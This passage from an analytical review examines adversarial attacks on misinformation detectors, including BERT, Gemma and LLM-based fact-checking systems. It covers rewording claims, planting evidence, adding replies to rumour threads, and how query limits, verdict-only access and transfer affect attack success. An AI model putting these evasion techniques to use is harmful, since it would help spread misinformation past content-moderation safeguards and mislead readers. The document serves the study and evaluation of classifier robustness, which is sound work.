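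*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking systems that search the web, makes a similar objection to attacks on evidence in general. It argues that such attacks often require more control over sources than anyone has on the open web, whereas every user controls the wording of their own claim.

This matters for BODEGA's results because most of the text is evidence, including more than three quarters of the characters in both the Bowie pair and the *Hannah and Her Sisters* pair. An attacker who could change only the claim about Bowie would have just seven words to edit. The published scores don't separate edits to the claim from edits to the evidence, such as the question mark in the passage about Sabbir Khan. If attacks could change only the claim, their success rates would probably be lower. BODEGA's software saves every successful example with the changes highlighted,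 so a researcher could count how many successes left the evidence unchanged.

A second objection concerns the definition of success. Suppose someone wants people to believe that *Hannah and Her Sisters* came out in 1987. The classifier rejects the claim because Wikipedia gives the year as 1986. The person changes the year in the article, and the classifier then labels the claim as supported.

If an attacker changes the evidence so that it supports a false claim, the attack fails by BODEGA's definition, because the classifier is correct to label the claim as supported by that evidence. But the false claim has still passed the fact check, which is what the attacker wanted. The definition leaves out this most obvious use of control over the evidence because it counts only edits after which the evidence still refutes the claim but the classifier no longer labels it as refuted.

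Both ways of counting success are reasonable. Judging an attack by the relation between the texts tests whether the classifier can compare a claim with evidence, while judging it by whether the claim is true tests the whole system, including its sources. A platform would care more about the second, although improving the classifier can't correct false evidence in a source such as a vandalised encyclopaedia.

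### Attacks on claims, on evidence and on pairs

Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, survey 53 attacks and divide them by what the attacker changes or creates.

| Target | Number of attacks | What the attacker does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 38 | Rewrites a claim or writes a new one | A wrong verdict on that claim, or a failure to find the evidence for it |
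| Evidence | 13 | Edits documents that the system searches, or adds new ones | A wrong verdict on the unchanged claim, or a failure to find the evidence for it |
| Pair | 2 | Writes a new claim together with new evidence | A wrong verdict on the new pair |

They leave out general work on text classifiers, including earlier work by Przybyła and colleagues, because it doesn't involve a complete fact-checking system. Such a system finds claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, gives a verdict and usually explains it. BODEGA tests only the verdict, using evidence people have already selected.

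Liu and colleagues require an attack on claims to lower accuracy while keeping each claim fluent and its label correct, so that a failure reflects bad reasoning rather than noise in the text. Some of the attacks they list could easily make the label wrong. One replaces the names of people and organisations with general terms, for example "Harvard University" with "university". If someone studied at Yale, the claim that they studied at Harvard University is false, but the claim that they studied at a university is true. Each claim changed in this way needs a new label.

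The success of an attack on evidence is generally judged against the truth of the claim. Some attacks rewrite a passage that refutes a claim so that it supports the claim, and succeed if the system then accepts it. Others add invented documents to the collection, and the system's accuracy falls as more are added. Another attack paraphrases the evidence but leaves out the details that matter for the claim. In one test, the system retrieved 54.4% of the altered passages, and its verdicts changed from "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information".

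The survey also describes Fact2Fiction, an attack that misled two recent fact-checking systems with planted evidence. This weakens the argument that only attacks on claims are realistic, but a test with planted documents doesn't show how easily an attacker could get them into a deployed system's search results.

In 2019, Schuster and colleagues found that the wording of FEVER's claims often reveals the label. Phrases such as "did not" are associated with particular labels, so a classifier can give the right answer without comparing the claim with the evidence. To test for this, they took existing claim-evidence pairs and wrote a second pair for each, with the same label but contradictory facts. They then swapped the evidence between the two.

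With the *Hannah and Her Sisters* example, the result would be four pairs:

| Year in the claim | Year in the evidence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1986 | Supported |
| 1987 | 1987 | Supported |
| 1986 | 1987 | Refuted |
| 1987 | 1986 | Refuted |

Each claim appears once with each label, so a classifier that reads only the claim gets half the answers right. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on these data fell by more than 20 percentage points, to below 60%. GPT-4 later wrote similar pairs in Chinese, and a strong Chinese model was 57.84% accurate on them, compared with 86.69% on ordinary data.

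In these tests, success means that a classifier gives the wrong verdict on a pair of claim and evidence with a known label. Some of the evidence is false, but that doesn't matter because the tests are meant to show whether the classifier compares the claim with the evidence.

These findings also suggest one way BODEGA's attacks may succeed. Its victim classifiers were trained on FEVER, so they may have learned the same clues. If a classifier rejects a claim mainly because it contains a phrase common in refuted claims, replacing that phrase with a synonym could get the claim accepted. This would be a real success, because the evidence would still refute the claim. BODEGA's published results don't show how often this happens.

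### New claims instead of changed ones

FEVER 2.0, the 2019 successor to the original competition, avoided the problem of labels that change. As Przybyła and colleagues explain, its attackers created and labelled new examples instead of altering existing ones. The three valid entries mainly used features known to be difficult for fact-checking systems, such as dates, arithmetic, ambiguous names, vague statements, and claims that require several steps of reasoning.

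Under FEVER 2.0's approach, "Hannah and Her Sisters is an American 1987 film" is a valid test claim. Its label is "refuted", and a system fails if it assigns any other label. The claim's similarity to other claims doesn't matter as long as its label is correct. FEVER 2.0 therefore shows which kinds of claim the systems get wrong, but not whether a person whose claim has been blocked could get it through by rewording it.

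Liu and colleagues report that one group of attack claims, SubsetNum, led to wrong verdicts more than 80% of the time on average. On these claims and others that mix facts from several sources, some systems also got a FEVER score of zero despite choosing the correct label, because they had not found the evidence that the score also requires. An attack can therefore succeed by this measure even if the system accepts no false claims.

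FactEval, a 2025 benchmark by Mamta and Cocarascu, applies 17 kinds of edit to existing claims and tests them on both large language models and older systems. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, all the models were vulnerable to small edits, and typing errors and phonetic spellings were among the most disruptive. Attacks succeeded most often against Llama 3, while an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 7B resisted them best when given few or no examples of the task. The Gemma 7B model that Przybyła's team trained for fact checking in BODEGA also resisted DeepWordBug's misspellings well.

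A typing error usually doesn't change what a claim says, so most claims edited this way should keep their original label. But readers can see the errors, so an attacker may not want to publish a claim full of odd spellings, even if it gets past the system.

### Systems that search the web

In two recent studies, the attacker controls only the claim, and the system searches for evidence itself. Because the evidence text isn't fixed, the studies take the correct verdict on each claim from the dataset. Both count an attack as successful only if the system gives a wrong verdict on a reworded claim that keeps its original meaning, but they check the meaning differently.

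Bethany and Chiang use 500 political statements from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Their attack program receives only the system's verdict, without a confidence score, and can test up to ten versions of each claim. A version counts as a success if the system gives the wrong verdict, the text passes two measures of similarity, and a language model finds in two separate checks that the core claim is the same and the text is coherent. They calculate the success rate only over claims that the system judged correctly before the attack.

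Ou and colleagues use 1,642 claims, about half of them true. They add a third condition, that the system's explanation must still be about the claim, because an irrelevant explanation would make a human checker suspicious. They run their attack program on one system and then use the resulting claims against three others.

| System | Study | Accuracy before the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
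| ICL | Bethany and Chiang | 71% | 30% |
| Verifact | Bethany and Chiang | 82% | 40% |
| ClaimBuster | Bethany and Chiang | 61% | 97% |
| Perplexity | Bethany and Chiang | 86% | 20% |
| HiSS | Ou and colleagues | 78% | 20% |
| LEMMA | Ou and colleagues | 66% | 19% |
| DEFAME | Ou and colleagues | 79% | 31% |

Anyone can use ClaimBuster and Perplexity through an API, while the others are research systems. In Ou and colleagues' study, the attack reduced DEFAME's accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%, the largest drop among the three target systems. Ou and colleagues also tried four kinds of edit from FactEval on the same systems, which succeeded on only 4.3% to 12.1% of the claims. One of these edits distorted the spelling so badly that HiSS often refused to give a verdict, and the researchers left that result out. Several systems in both studies ran on language models that are now old, so the rates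 may differ for current ones.

Bethany and Chiang report an average success rate of 46.92%, but this falls to about 30% without ClaimBuster. ClaimBuster often returned "not enough information" for the reworded claims, and they count this as a wrong verdict because all the claims should be checkable.

Whether a false claim with this answer stays up depends on what the platform does next. If the platform acts only on claims that the system calls false, the post stays up. If it sends unclear cases to a person, the attack has gained little. In either case the system hasn't accepted the claim, so the 97% is weak evidence of how often a false claim passes as supported. The figures for the other systems are better evidence.

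### Is the reworded claim still false?

To set their limits on similarity, Bethany and Chiang had three people compare 200 original claims with reworded versions. The limits are strict enough that no version the judges had rejected passed all the checks. But the researchers chose the limits on the same 200 pairs, so they may work less well on new ones. The judges also disagreed somewhat on whether the meaning was the same, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

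A more specific reason for doubt is that the successful versions used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals. Suppose a politician claims that a law doubled unemployment, and the evidence refutes the claim. The same evidence may not refute the statement that the law reportedly doubled unemployment, which is true if somebody reported it. A reader may well take the same message from both statements, which would satisfy the attacker, but a careful fact-checker could give them different verdicts.

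Bethany and Chiang also tried simplifying each reworded claim before the system checked it, with instructions that included removing ambiguous qualifiers. This step eliminated between 40% and 65% of the successful attacks, depending on the system. That fits the suspicion that qualifiers had affected the verdicts, but the step also shortened the sentences and simplified their structure, so we can't tell which change mattered.

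Ou and colleagues use two standards to judge whether a reworded claim keeps the meaning of the original. While their program searches for a rewording, each claim must follow from the other. For the final count, the two claims only have to avoid contradicting each other, but people check the pairs that fail the stricter standard. The looser standard would be too weak without that check. For example, "David Bowie also sold records in Jamaica" doesn't contradict the claim that he only sold records there, but the first is true and the second is false.

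On the practice system, the attack changed 42.1% of the verdicts, but the valid success rate, which counts only changes that passed the final check, was 36.6%. When the researchers switched off the part of the program that is meant to preserve the meaning during the search, the attack changed slightly more verdicts, 43.3%, but the valid success rate fell to 23.1% because nearly half of those changes failed the final check. A study that counted every changed verdict would have ranked this version above the original.

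Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) apply a much looser standard in *Toward a Safer Web*. They use a language model to turn false headlines into longer texts or questions, then test whether a system still flags them. The model may invent details, since these may make a false headline more believable. Such a text would be a very poor adversarial example by BODEGA's character score. Yet added details can't make a false statement true as long as the text still asserts it. The longer text can therefore keep its original label, unlike the claim with one changed digit.

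### False claims accepted and true claims rejected

Both studies of web-searching systems count wrong verdicts in either direction. This makes little difference in Bethany and Chiang's data, because about 85% of the statements in the full dataset are false. It matters more for Ou and colleagues, whose data are balanced.

Their published figures for the practice system allow an estimate of how many false claims it accepted. The attack reduced the system's accuracy from about 85% to 40% on claims in the class they call positive, and from about 96% to 75% on those in the other class. If "positive" means false, as the labels in their definition of the attack suggest, the share of false claims that the system accepted rose from about 15% to 60%. If it means true, as is common in work on fact checking, the share rose only from about 4% to 25%, and most of the attack's successes were true claims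 that the system then rejected.

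## When has a rumour thread passed as reliable information?

In BODEGA's rumour task, a targeted attack succeeds when the classifier flags the original Twitter thread, which starts from a rumour, but labels the modified thread a non-rumour. A rumour lacks a reliable source but may still be true. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, 2017) explains that calling a post a rumour means only that its content was unverified when it was posted. *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads* (2017) describes 330 rumour threads, of which 159 turned out to be true, 68 turned out to be false and 103 remained unverified.

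In BODEGA's two published examples, the thread's label contradicts the truth of its opening post. Both threads concern the attack on the French satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015. The thread labelled credible begins with the French interior minister's statement that three gunmen were involved, but there were two. The thread labelled a rumour begins with "Reports: #CharlieHebdo suspects killed", and the police did kill both gunmen.

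The label depends on where the first post got its information, and the wording shows this only indirectly. The classifier's input doesn't include the name of the account that wrote the first post, although replies often mention it. In the rumour example, the replies are addressed to @HuffingtonPost, an established news outlet. The post is probably a rumour because it cites "Reports" without identifying whose they are.

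### Where the threads and labels come from

The data started with PHEME, a collection of Twitter threads about breaking news. Journalists from Swissinfo, part of the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation, followed major events together with researchers from the University of Warwick and labelled widely shared posts as rumours or non-rumours. Han, Gao and Ciravegna (2019), in *Neural Language Model Based Training Data Augmentation*, took five of these events: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney siege, the Ottawa shooting, the unrest in Ferguson and the Germanwings plane crash. PHEME has 1,972 rumours and 3,830 non-rumours about them. Han and colleagues added the 2013 Boston marathon bombings and then extended the data for all six events automatically:

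1. They listed the known rumours about each event as short reference sentences, such as "The Sydney airspace has been closed".
2. They used a language model to measure how similar other tweets about the event were to these sentences, on a scale where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated.
3. They labelled a tweet as a rumour if it scored at least 0.80 against any reference sentence, and as a non-rumour if it scored below 0.27 against all of them. They left out everything in between.
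4. They collected the replies and dropped tweets that had none.

They chose a threshold of 0.80 because about 90% of the tweet pairs above it in a standard test set were paraphrases. But a score above 0.80 shows only that two tweets say much the same thing, not that the new tweet lacks a reliable source. If the police had confirmed one of the rumours, a tweet quoting them could still have been labelled a "rumour".

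The matches aren't always paraphrases. A tweet saying that Uber promised free rides during the Sydney siege scored 0.82 against the rumour that Uber had raised its prices. Han and colleagues note that the two contradict each other, but see such matches as a strength because the method also finds related rumours. Some of the hand-made labels are odd too. The posts under the Sydney airspace rumour include a news outlet's correction of its own earlier report.

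Przybyła and colleagues trained the victim classifiers on threads about five events and kept those about the Charlie Hebdo attack for testing. The dataset's public record, *Augmented dataset of rumours and non-rumours for rumour detection*, lists 812 rumours and 1,673 non-rumours for that event. These add up to 2,485 threads, the same total as in BODEGA, which uses 415 for the adversarial attacks and keeps 2,070 in reserve.

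PHEME contains only 458 rumours about Charlie Hebdo, so at least 354 of the 812, or 44%, have automatic labels. If the attack set has the same mix, about 60 of its roughly 136 rumours were labelled automatically. Some of these may not be rumours, so the classifier's verdict may be correct in some attacks recorded as successes, as with mislabelled news articles.

### Testing on a single event

Keeping a whole event for testing prevents the classifiers from simply recognising rumours they saw in training, but one event may not be typical. Han and colleagues trained a rumour detector on their extended data and tested it on each of the five PHEME events in turn, leaving that event out of training. The F-score ranged from 0.575 for the Germanwings crash to 0.767 for Charlie Hebdo. BODEGA's victim classifiers might therefore have caught fewer rumours about another event, and it is unclear whether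 those rumours would have been easier or harder to attack.

Charlie Hebdo rumour threads are also shorter than the non-rumour threads, with a median of five replies compared with 16. For the Sydney siege, the medians are four for rumours and three for non-rumours. A classifier or an attack may therefore do better or worse on Charlie Hebdo rumours simply because the threads are short.

The threads aren't independent. Han and colleagues had 60 reference sentences for Charlie Hebdo, so many of the rumour threads are probably versions of the same few dozen stories. An edit that works on one version may well work on the others, so the 136 rumours are weaker evidence than 136 unrelated ones would be.

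### Does the edited thread still start from a rumour?

The table shows some invented edits to the post "Reports: #CharlieHebdo suspects killed".

| Edit | Still a rumour? | Same message? |
|---|---|---|
| "killed" → "dead" | Yes | Yes |
| "killed" → "arrested" | Yes | No |
| "Reports" → "Police" | Yes, if the police had said no such thing | Yes, but more believable |

The first edit is a clear success if the classifier then passes the thread. The second shows that requiring the correct label to stay the same is a weak test for this task. In fact checking, changing a detail can make a false claim true, but a rumour with a changed detail is usually still a rumour, because the new version has no reliable source either. If the classifier passes that version, it has made an error, but the attacker has spread a different story from the one intended.

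An edit can more easily change the correct label of a non-rumour than that of a rumour. If an attack changes "three gunmen" to "four gunmen" in the interior minister's statement, the thread now starts with something the minister never said. It has arguably become a rumour, so a classifier that flags it is right.

The third edit, which invents a source, is the hardest to judge. The true label is still "rumour", and the attacker gets what they want. But a classifier given only the text has no way to detect that the police said nothing, and a human reader without other information would make the same error. The error shows the limits of judging a source from wording more than brittleness in the classifier.

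To check an edited thread, annotators would have to decide whether the first post still makes the same statement and whether a reliable source had confirmed that statement when the post appeared. The second judgement is difficult years later, because a new annotator would have to reconstruct what was known at a particular hour, whereas the PHEME journalists could follow the events as they happened.

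Przybyła and colleagues did a simpler manual check, again of BERT-ATTACK's 20 highest-scoring examples against the BiLSTM. In eight, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply, more than in any other task. Five kept exactly the same meaning, two changed only the grammar, three changed the meaning slightly, and two changed only messages that weren't crucial. Przybyła and colleagues explain that one or two words can alter the meaning of a whole thread because the replies don't repeat the first post and often drift from its topic.

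These attacks were untargeted, so the eight failures may be weak evidence about rumours. BERT-ATTACK changed about 328 of the BiLSTM's predictions, and at most about 130 of those were for rumours that the BiLSTM had correctly identified.

### The solidarity cartoons

One of the 20 examples is a thread that begins with a link to some of the best cartoons "drawn & shared in solidarity" with Charlie Hebdo. BERT-ATTACK changed the quoted words to "contributed & held in friendship", which changed the BiLSTM's classification. Przybyła and colleagues class the edit as a small change in meaning that is unlikely to affect the correct label. That seems right, although the new wording is clumsy enough for a reader to notice.

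However, misinformation probably did not get through. The post shares cartoons and makes no claim that needs verifying, so it was probably a non-rumour. Przybyła and colleagues don't report its label or which way the prediction changed. If the BiLSTM first classified it correctly, the attack caused a harmless post to be flagged.

The most dubious statement in the thread is a reply claiming that war profiteers killed Princess Diana. The reply doesn't affect the label, which concerns only the first post. A thread can therefore be labelled reliable while its replies spread rumours, and an attack that gets such a reply past the classifier isn't a success under BODEGA's targeted definition.

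### Who controls the replies?

Przybyła and colleagues defend letting attacks change other users' replies by pointing out that anyone can influence a thread with replies from anonymous accounts. But such accounts only let an attacker add replies, not edit other people's.

An attacker who starts a rumour can reword the first post before publishing it and add replies from other accounts afterwards. Tong and colleagues treat these as separate attacks that require different abilities, because the publisher controls the post's text, while anyone can comment. BODEGA's attacks match neither exactly. They would be realistic if the attacker ran every account in the thread, which is conceivable for a rumour with five replies but much less so for a long discussion.

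The published scores don't show how often an attack succeeded by changing only the first post. In the cartoon example, both changes were in the first post, so its author could have made them. If attacks could not change other people's replies, they would probably succeed less often.

Success is easier to judge when an attack only adds replies, because the rumour is left as it was and its meaning and label can't have changed. But added replies lower BODEGA's character score. Suppose a thread has a first post and five replies, each 100 characters long. Adding two more replies of the same length increases the total from 600 characters to 800, which gives a score of 1 − 200/800, or 0.75. Changing "killed" to "arrested" in the original thread takes only six edits and gives a score of 0.99, although it replaces the rumour with a different one.

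### What counts as success when the attacker adds replies

Studies of added replies judge the new messages or limit their number, instead of comparing the whole thread with the original. The table compares two of these studies with BODEGA. The second, *SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tests a defence for rumour detectors that use a thread's structure as well as its text.

| Study | What the attacker may do | What counts as success | What limits the attack |
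|---|---|---|---|
| BODEGA, targeted | Reword any part of the thread | A caught rumour passes as a non-rumour | Similarity to the original lowers or raises the score |
| Le and colleagues | Add comments | The detector gives the label the attacker chose | Comments should be well written and relevant |
| Zhang and colleagues | Add up to 50 messages | A rumour passes as a non-rumour | The number of messages |

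Le and colleagues require generated comments to be well written and relevant because a platform might filter out comments that are misspelled or off topic. When they tested a filter of their own, the success rates of two older methods that alter characters or words fell by about two thirds, while their own method still did best. The filter also removed around a third of the real comments in their test, which would be a drawback in practice. When people were shown a generated comment next to a human one, 54% of their answers identified the generated one, which is close to guessing.

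The method was also tested on PHEME. After the attack, five detectors that the attack program had no access to labelled 76% to 89% of cases "real". A baseline in the same results is already between 50% and 61%. If that is how often the detectors assign "real" without an attack, the success rate includes threads that would have passed anyway. Copying a real comment from a related "real" thread brought the rate to between 64% and 82%, so detectors that use comments can be misled without specially written text.

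Zhang and colleagues attack only rumours, as in BODEGA's targeted setting, and stop as soon as the detector labels the thread a non-rumour. They report the detector's accuracy under attack. In the worst case, on threads from the Chinese platform Weibo, accuracy fell from 92% to 49%. The attack probably made the detector miss most rumours. About half of the threads are rumours, so if the accuracy covers both classes, a fall of 43 percentage points means that about 86% of all the rumours went from caught to missed. Accuracy would stay near 50% even if every rumour passed, because the non-rumours would keep their correct labels. With the defence, which trains the detector to rely less on a few influential messages, accuracy under the same attack was 85%.

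The limit of 50 messages is meant to keep the attack inconspicuous. It plausibly does so for the average thread in the Twitter data, which has 1,111 posts. But the shortest thread has only ten, and 50 new messages would far outnumber the original posts. A limit proportional to the thread's length would make more sense.

### How many threads got through

In untargeted attacks with unlimited queries, BERT-ATTACK has the best average BODEGA score on rumours, 0.25, and changes 62% of verdicts. The best methods on the other tasks score between 0.49 and 0.57. Part of the gap may arise because the semantic scores are unreliable for tweets. Przybyła and colleagues also note that tweets are hard for attack methods built on models of ordinary prose, and that each post in a thread may give some sign of credibility, so an attacker has to change many of them.

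If extra posts make an attack harder, rumours the classifier catches should be easier to attack than the average thread, because Charlie Hebdo rumours have far fewer replies than non-rumours. Przybyła and colleagues' results fit this. Against the BiLSTM, BERT-ATTACK changed 11% of the characters in its successful attacks overall but only 3% in those on caught rumours. However, a classifier that leans towards "non-rumour" could produce the same pattern, so thread length may not be the cause.

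The next table shows the share of caught rumours that passed as non-rumours after a targeted attack.

| Method | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 95% | 69% | 93% | 100% |
| Genetic | 96% | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| DeepWordBug | 91% | 56% | 35% | 31% |

The 100% for Gemma 7B covers at least about 77 rumours, judging by the model's F-score, but we don't know how many kept their original meaning. DeepWordBug, whose misspellings usually leave a rumour readable, got fewer past the Gemma models, but still about a third of the rumours the models had caught before the attack.

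Untargeted scores were much higher in the 2024 shared task. Przybyła and colleagues report that the OpenFact team had the best BODEGA score on rumours against all three victim classifiers, including the RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks.

| Victim | Method | Verdicts changed | Semantic | BODEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | BERT-ATTACK | 79% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| BiLSTM | OpenFact | 95% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
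| BERT | BERT-ATTACK | 44% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| BERT | OpenFact | 78% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | BERT-ATTACK | 41% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| RoBERTa | OpenFact | 71% | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The semantic score roughly doubled against each victim and contributed more to the improvement than the extra changed verdicts did. Some of that increase may not be real. SINAI and DeepWordBug both edit single characters and changed about 1% of the text or less, yet their semantic scores against the BiLSTM are 0.85 and 0.68. OpenFact changed more of the text than either and scored 0.91. The kind of edit may explain part of these differences, but how each program handles tweet formatting could also matter. Formatting seems to affect the scores for news articles too.

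The rise in changed verdicts doesn't depend on the semantic score, and it is large against BERT. Rumour detection was still the most resistant task. TextTrojaners changed the most BERT verdicts on it, 80%, whereas on each of the other four tasks at least one team changed 98% or more. The unchanged 20% is about 83 threads, roughly as many as the rumours BERT must have caught before the attack, so the overall figure can't show how many rumours passed as reliable. The older attacks suggest, however, that caught rumours were among the easier threads to change.

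## How much does success depend on the number of tries and on the classifier attacked?

Most of the success rates in the earlier sections come from attacks with no limit on the number of versions of a text they could test. On a real platform, the attacker has to submit each version as a post, wait to see whether it appears, and risk losing the account. An edit that works only after thousands of tries may be of no use to someone spreading misinformation.

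BODEGA records the number of queries but doesn't limit it. Przybyła and colleagues explain that some services allow very few submissions and others many more, so no single limit would suit them all. An attacker who knows the victim's training data could also train a similar classifier and query that one freely.

Attacks on long texts need many queries on average. BERT-ATTACK makes 860 per rumour thread and 910 per news article, and the genetic algorithm makes 2,605 per thread. The highest average is from the 2024 shared task, where Przybyła and colleagues report that the TextTrojaners team needed 15,458 queries per rumour thread against RoBERTa. An attacker submitting 50 posts a day would take about ten months to make that many. A rumour about the Charlie Hebdo suspects was settled within days, so the attack would finish long after the rumour had stopped being useful.

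An attack uses some of its queries to decide which words to change. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, which develops the TextTrojaners program further, tests a tool called LIME for this purpose. LIME makes many altered copies of a text and records how the victim's scores change. The researchers reduced the number of copies from 5,000 to 500, but the program still makes hundreds of queries before it tries any replacements.

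Other entries in the shared task needed far fewer queries. On fact checking, the TurQUaz team changed every verdict of all three victim classifiers with an average of 39 queries per text against the BiLSTM, 71 against BERT and 91 against RoBERTa. The number of queries used by the winning team, OpenFact, is unknown because it didn't submit its counts. The leaderboard ignores query counts, so it can't show which entry would be the most dangerous in practice.

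### Can an attacker practise on a copy?

Limiting queries gives little protection if an attacker can find an edit that misleads their own classifier and then submit it to the platform once. This works only if the edit transfers, meaning that it also misleads the platform's classifier.

*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) states that adversarial examples don't transfer to models other than the one the attacker found them for. The BODEGA paper expects classifiers built on BERT to share BERT's weaknesses. Both can be true, because two classifiers can be equally easy to attack even if the same edits don't work on both.

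Claims that Ou and colleagues reworded to mislead one fact-checking system also misled three others, though in fewer than a third of cases, so it seems too strong to say that adversarial examples don't transfer. An attacker who practises on a copy of a system should expect many failures on the real one, but some successes.

### When the attacker sees only verdicts

The attacks in BODEGA also benefit from the victim's confidence scores, which platforms normally don't show. Suppose a 20-word sentence passes only if two particular words change, and each word has five possible replacements. An attacker who sees scores can try all 100 single replacements, keep the one that lowers the score most, and try the rest on top of it. That takes fewer than 200 queries if the best first step is part of the solution. An attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell which single replacements help, because they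 all fail, and may have to test most of the 4,750 possible pairs.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* presents the attack's dependence on the classifier's scores as a deliberate choice. A service that runs a filter can see its scores and test it with the attack program, but an outsider who sees only "rejected" can't use the program directly.

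Hiding the scores doesn't stop every attack, though. Bethany and Chiang's program misled fact-checking systems using only their verdicts and at most ten tries per claim. But those systems returned a verdict on every submission. A platform's users often get less information, because the platform may publish a post and remove it later, or limit its reach without telling the author.

### Fifty queries per text

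*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* presents TREPAT, an attack program that rewords texts with a language model and is designed to work with few queries. The researchers set the main limit at 50 queries per text. They note that platforms don't disclose how many posts they accept from one user, but that estimates range from 10 to 100 a day. As examples of these estimates, they cite help pages from Simplified and Buffer, two services for managing social media accounts.

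These limits apply to ordinary posting, not to repeated attempts to publish one message. A platform might detect 50 versions of the same rumour long before the account reached its daily limit, while someone with many accounts or several days could make more than 50 attempts. A limit of 50 attempts is therefore a rough guess, but it is much closer to real conditions than thousands of queries.

The simple version of TREPAT submits the language model's rephrasings as they are. The full version takes small changes from them and combines the most promising, guided by the victim classifier's scores.

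The table shows BODEGA scores against BERT, with the share of changed verdicts in brackets. The figures for attacks with no limit on the number of tries come from the BODEGA paper.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT simple, 50 queries | TREPAT full, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.60 (96%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.26 (30%) | 0.17 (19%) |
| Propaganda | 0.43 (70%) | 0.23 (35%) | 0.16 (56%) | 0.23 (39%) |
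| Fact checking | 0.53 (77%) | 0.23 (31%) | 0.38 (64%) | 0.33 (44%) |
| Rumours | 0.18 (44%) | 0.03 (5%) | 0.10 (17%) | 0.12 (14%) |

Limiting BERT-ATTACK to 50 queries reduces its success on news articles from changing nearly every verdict to changing none. This result reflects the method more than the classifier, because BERT-ATTACK first removes each word in turn to see how much it matters, which takes one query per word. The articles are much longer than 50 words, so it uses up its queries before it replaces any words. A version that skips this step and picks words at random changed 11% of BERT's verdicts on news and 28% of those of the smaller Gemma model.

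With a limit of 50 queries per article, TREPAT's simple version changed BERT's verdict on 120 of the 400 news articles (30%). It averaged 38 queries per article, including the failures. If each failed attack used all 50 queries, the successful ones averaged only about 11. The same calculation for fact checking gives about 12. Even a limit of 20 might therefore not stop most of the successful attacks.

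On propaganda, the simple version changed more verdicts than the full version but had a lower BODEGA score, because rephrasing a whole sentence leaves less of the original. Its semantic score was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the full version. On news, where a rephrased passage is a small part of the text, the simple version scored 0.90.

Judged by changed verdicts, the query limit makes rumour detection much harder to attack, but the BODEGA score understates this effect. With 50 queries, TREPAT's full version scored 0.12, two thirds of what BERT-ATTACK scored without a limit. But it changed only 14% of the verdicts, compared with 44% for BERT-ATTACK. TREPAT's score is relatively high because its semantic score is about twice that of BERT-ATTACK, and BLEURT, which is used to calculate the semantic score, is unreliable on tweets.

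All these results seem to be for untargeted attacks, since the percentages fit the full attack sets (35% on propaganda is 144 of the 416 sentences). They don't measure how much misinformation got past the classifiers within 50 queries.

One of the two TREPAT versions had the best score, or tied for it, in 15 of the 16 combinations of four victims and four tasks. The exception was propaganda against the larger Gemma model, where BERT-ATTACK did slightly better. The propaganda sentences are short enough for BERT-ATTACK to test the words and try some replacements within 50 queries.

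The size of the language model that wrote the rephrasings made little difference. In preliminary tests of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, no model was best on every task, and the smallest did best on news and rumours. The researchers chose OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, because its development was unusually open.

### How the ranking changes with the limit

The researchers also compared the methods with limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, averaging over all tasks and victim classifiers. At 10, 50 and 100 queries, both versions of TREPAT clearly outperformed BERT-ATTACK, its faster variant and BeamAttack. BeamAttack had an advantage only at 250 queries.

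BeamAttack's results show how misleading a test with no query limit can be. It scores 0.84 against BERT on hyperpartisan news without a limit but 0 with 50 queries, although the researchers had chosen settings that reduced its search. They acknowledge that better tuning might help BeamAttack and other older methods. The comparison therefore shows that TREPAT suits a tight limit, but it doesn't show that the older methods must fail under one.

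### An attacker who learns from earlier attacks

The attacks described so far start afresh with every text. An organisation that publishes misinformation for years could instead learn which changes tend to work on a particular classifier. Przybyła and colleagues mention Russia's Internet Research Agency as one that could build up such experience. Their program, XARELLO, learns by trial and error in an adaptation phase. It replaces words or parts of words in practice texts and gets a reward when the classifier's score moves towards the other verdict. It then attacks new texts without learning further.

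For targeted attacks, the table shows the share of correctly flagged texts that the victim classifier no longer flagged after the attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 82% (316) | 47% (691) | 78% (366) |
| Propaganda | 100% (10) | 91% (53) | 99% (23) |
| Fact checking | 100% (5) | 100% (8) | Over 99% (8) |
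| Rumours | 100% (6) | 88% (223) | 100% (46) |

On fact checking, XARELLO changed BERT's label to "supported" for every claim that BERT had correctly labelled "refuted", using about eight queries per claim. BERT-ATTACK did this for 62% of the claims, using 207 queries per claim. Without its adaptation phase, XARELLO succeeded on 74% of the claims with 101 queries each, so most of the difference in success rate comes from learning.

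News articles were the exception. Of the hyperpartisan articles that BERT had caught, XARELLO got 47% past it, compared with 95% for BERT-ATTACK. A long article offers more than 10,000 possible replacements. In the adaptation phase, XARELLO could make only five changes before starting again, so it rarely found a successful combination to learn from.

The query counts leave out the adaptation phase. For fact checking, XARELLO trained on 3,200 texts in 20 rounds, with up to 25 tries per text in each round. That allows up to 1.6 million tries, though the actual number was lower because the program stopped early when it succeeded. In the untargeted tests on BERT, XARELLO used about 140 fewer queries per claim than BERT-ATTACK. If training took all 1.6 million tries, an attacker would have to process more than 11,000 claims to save as many queries as the training used. The platform would also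 have to leave its classifier unchanged in the meantime.

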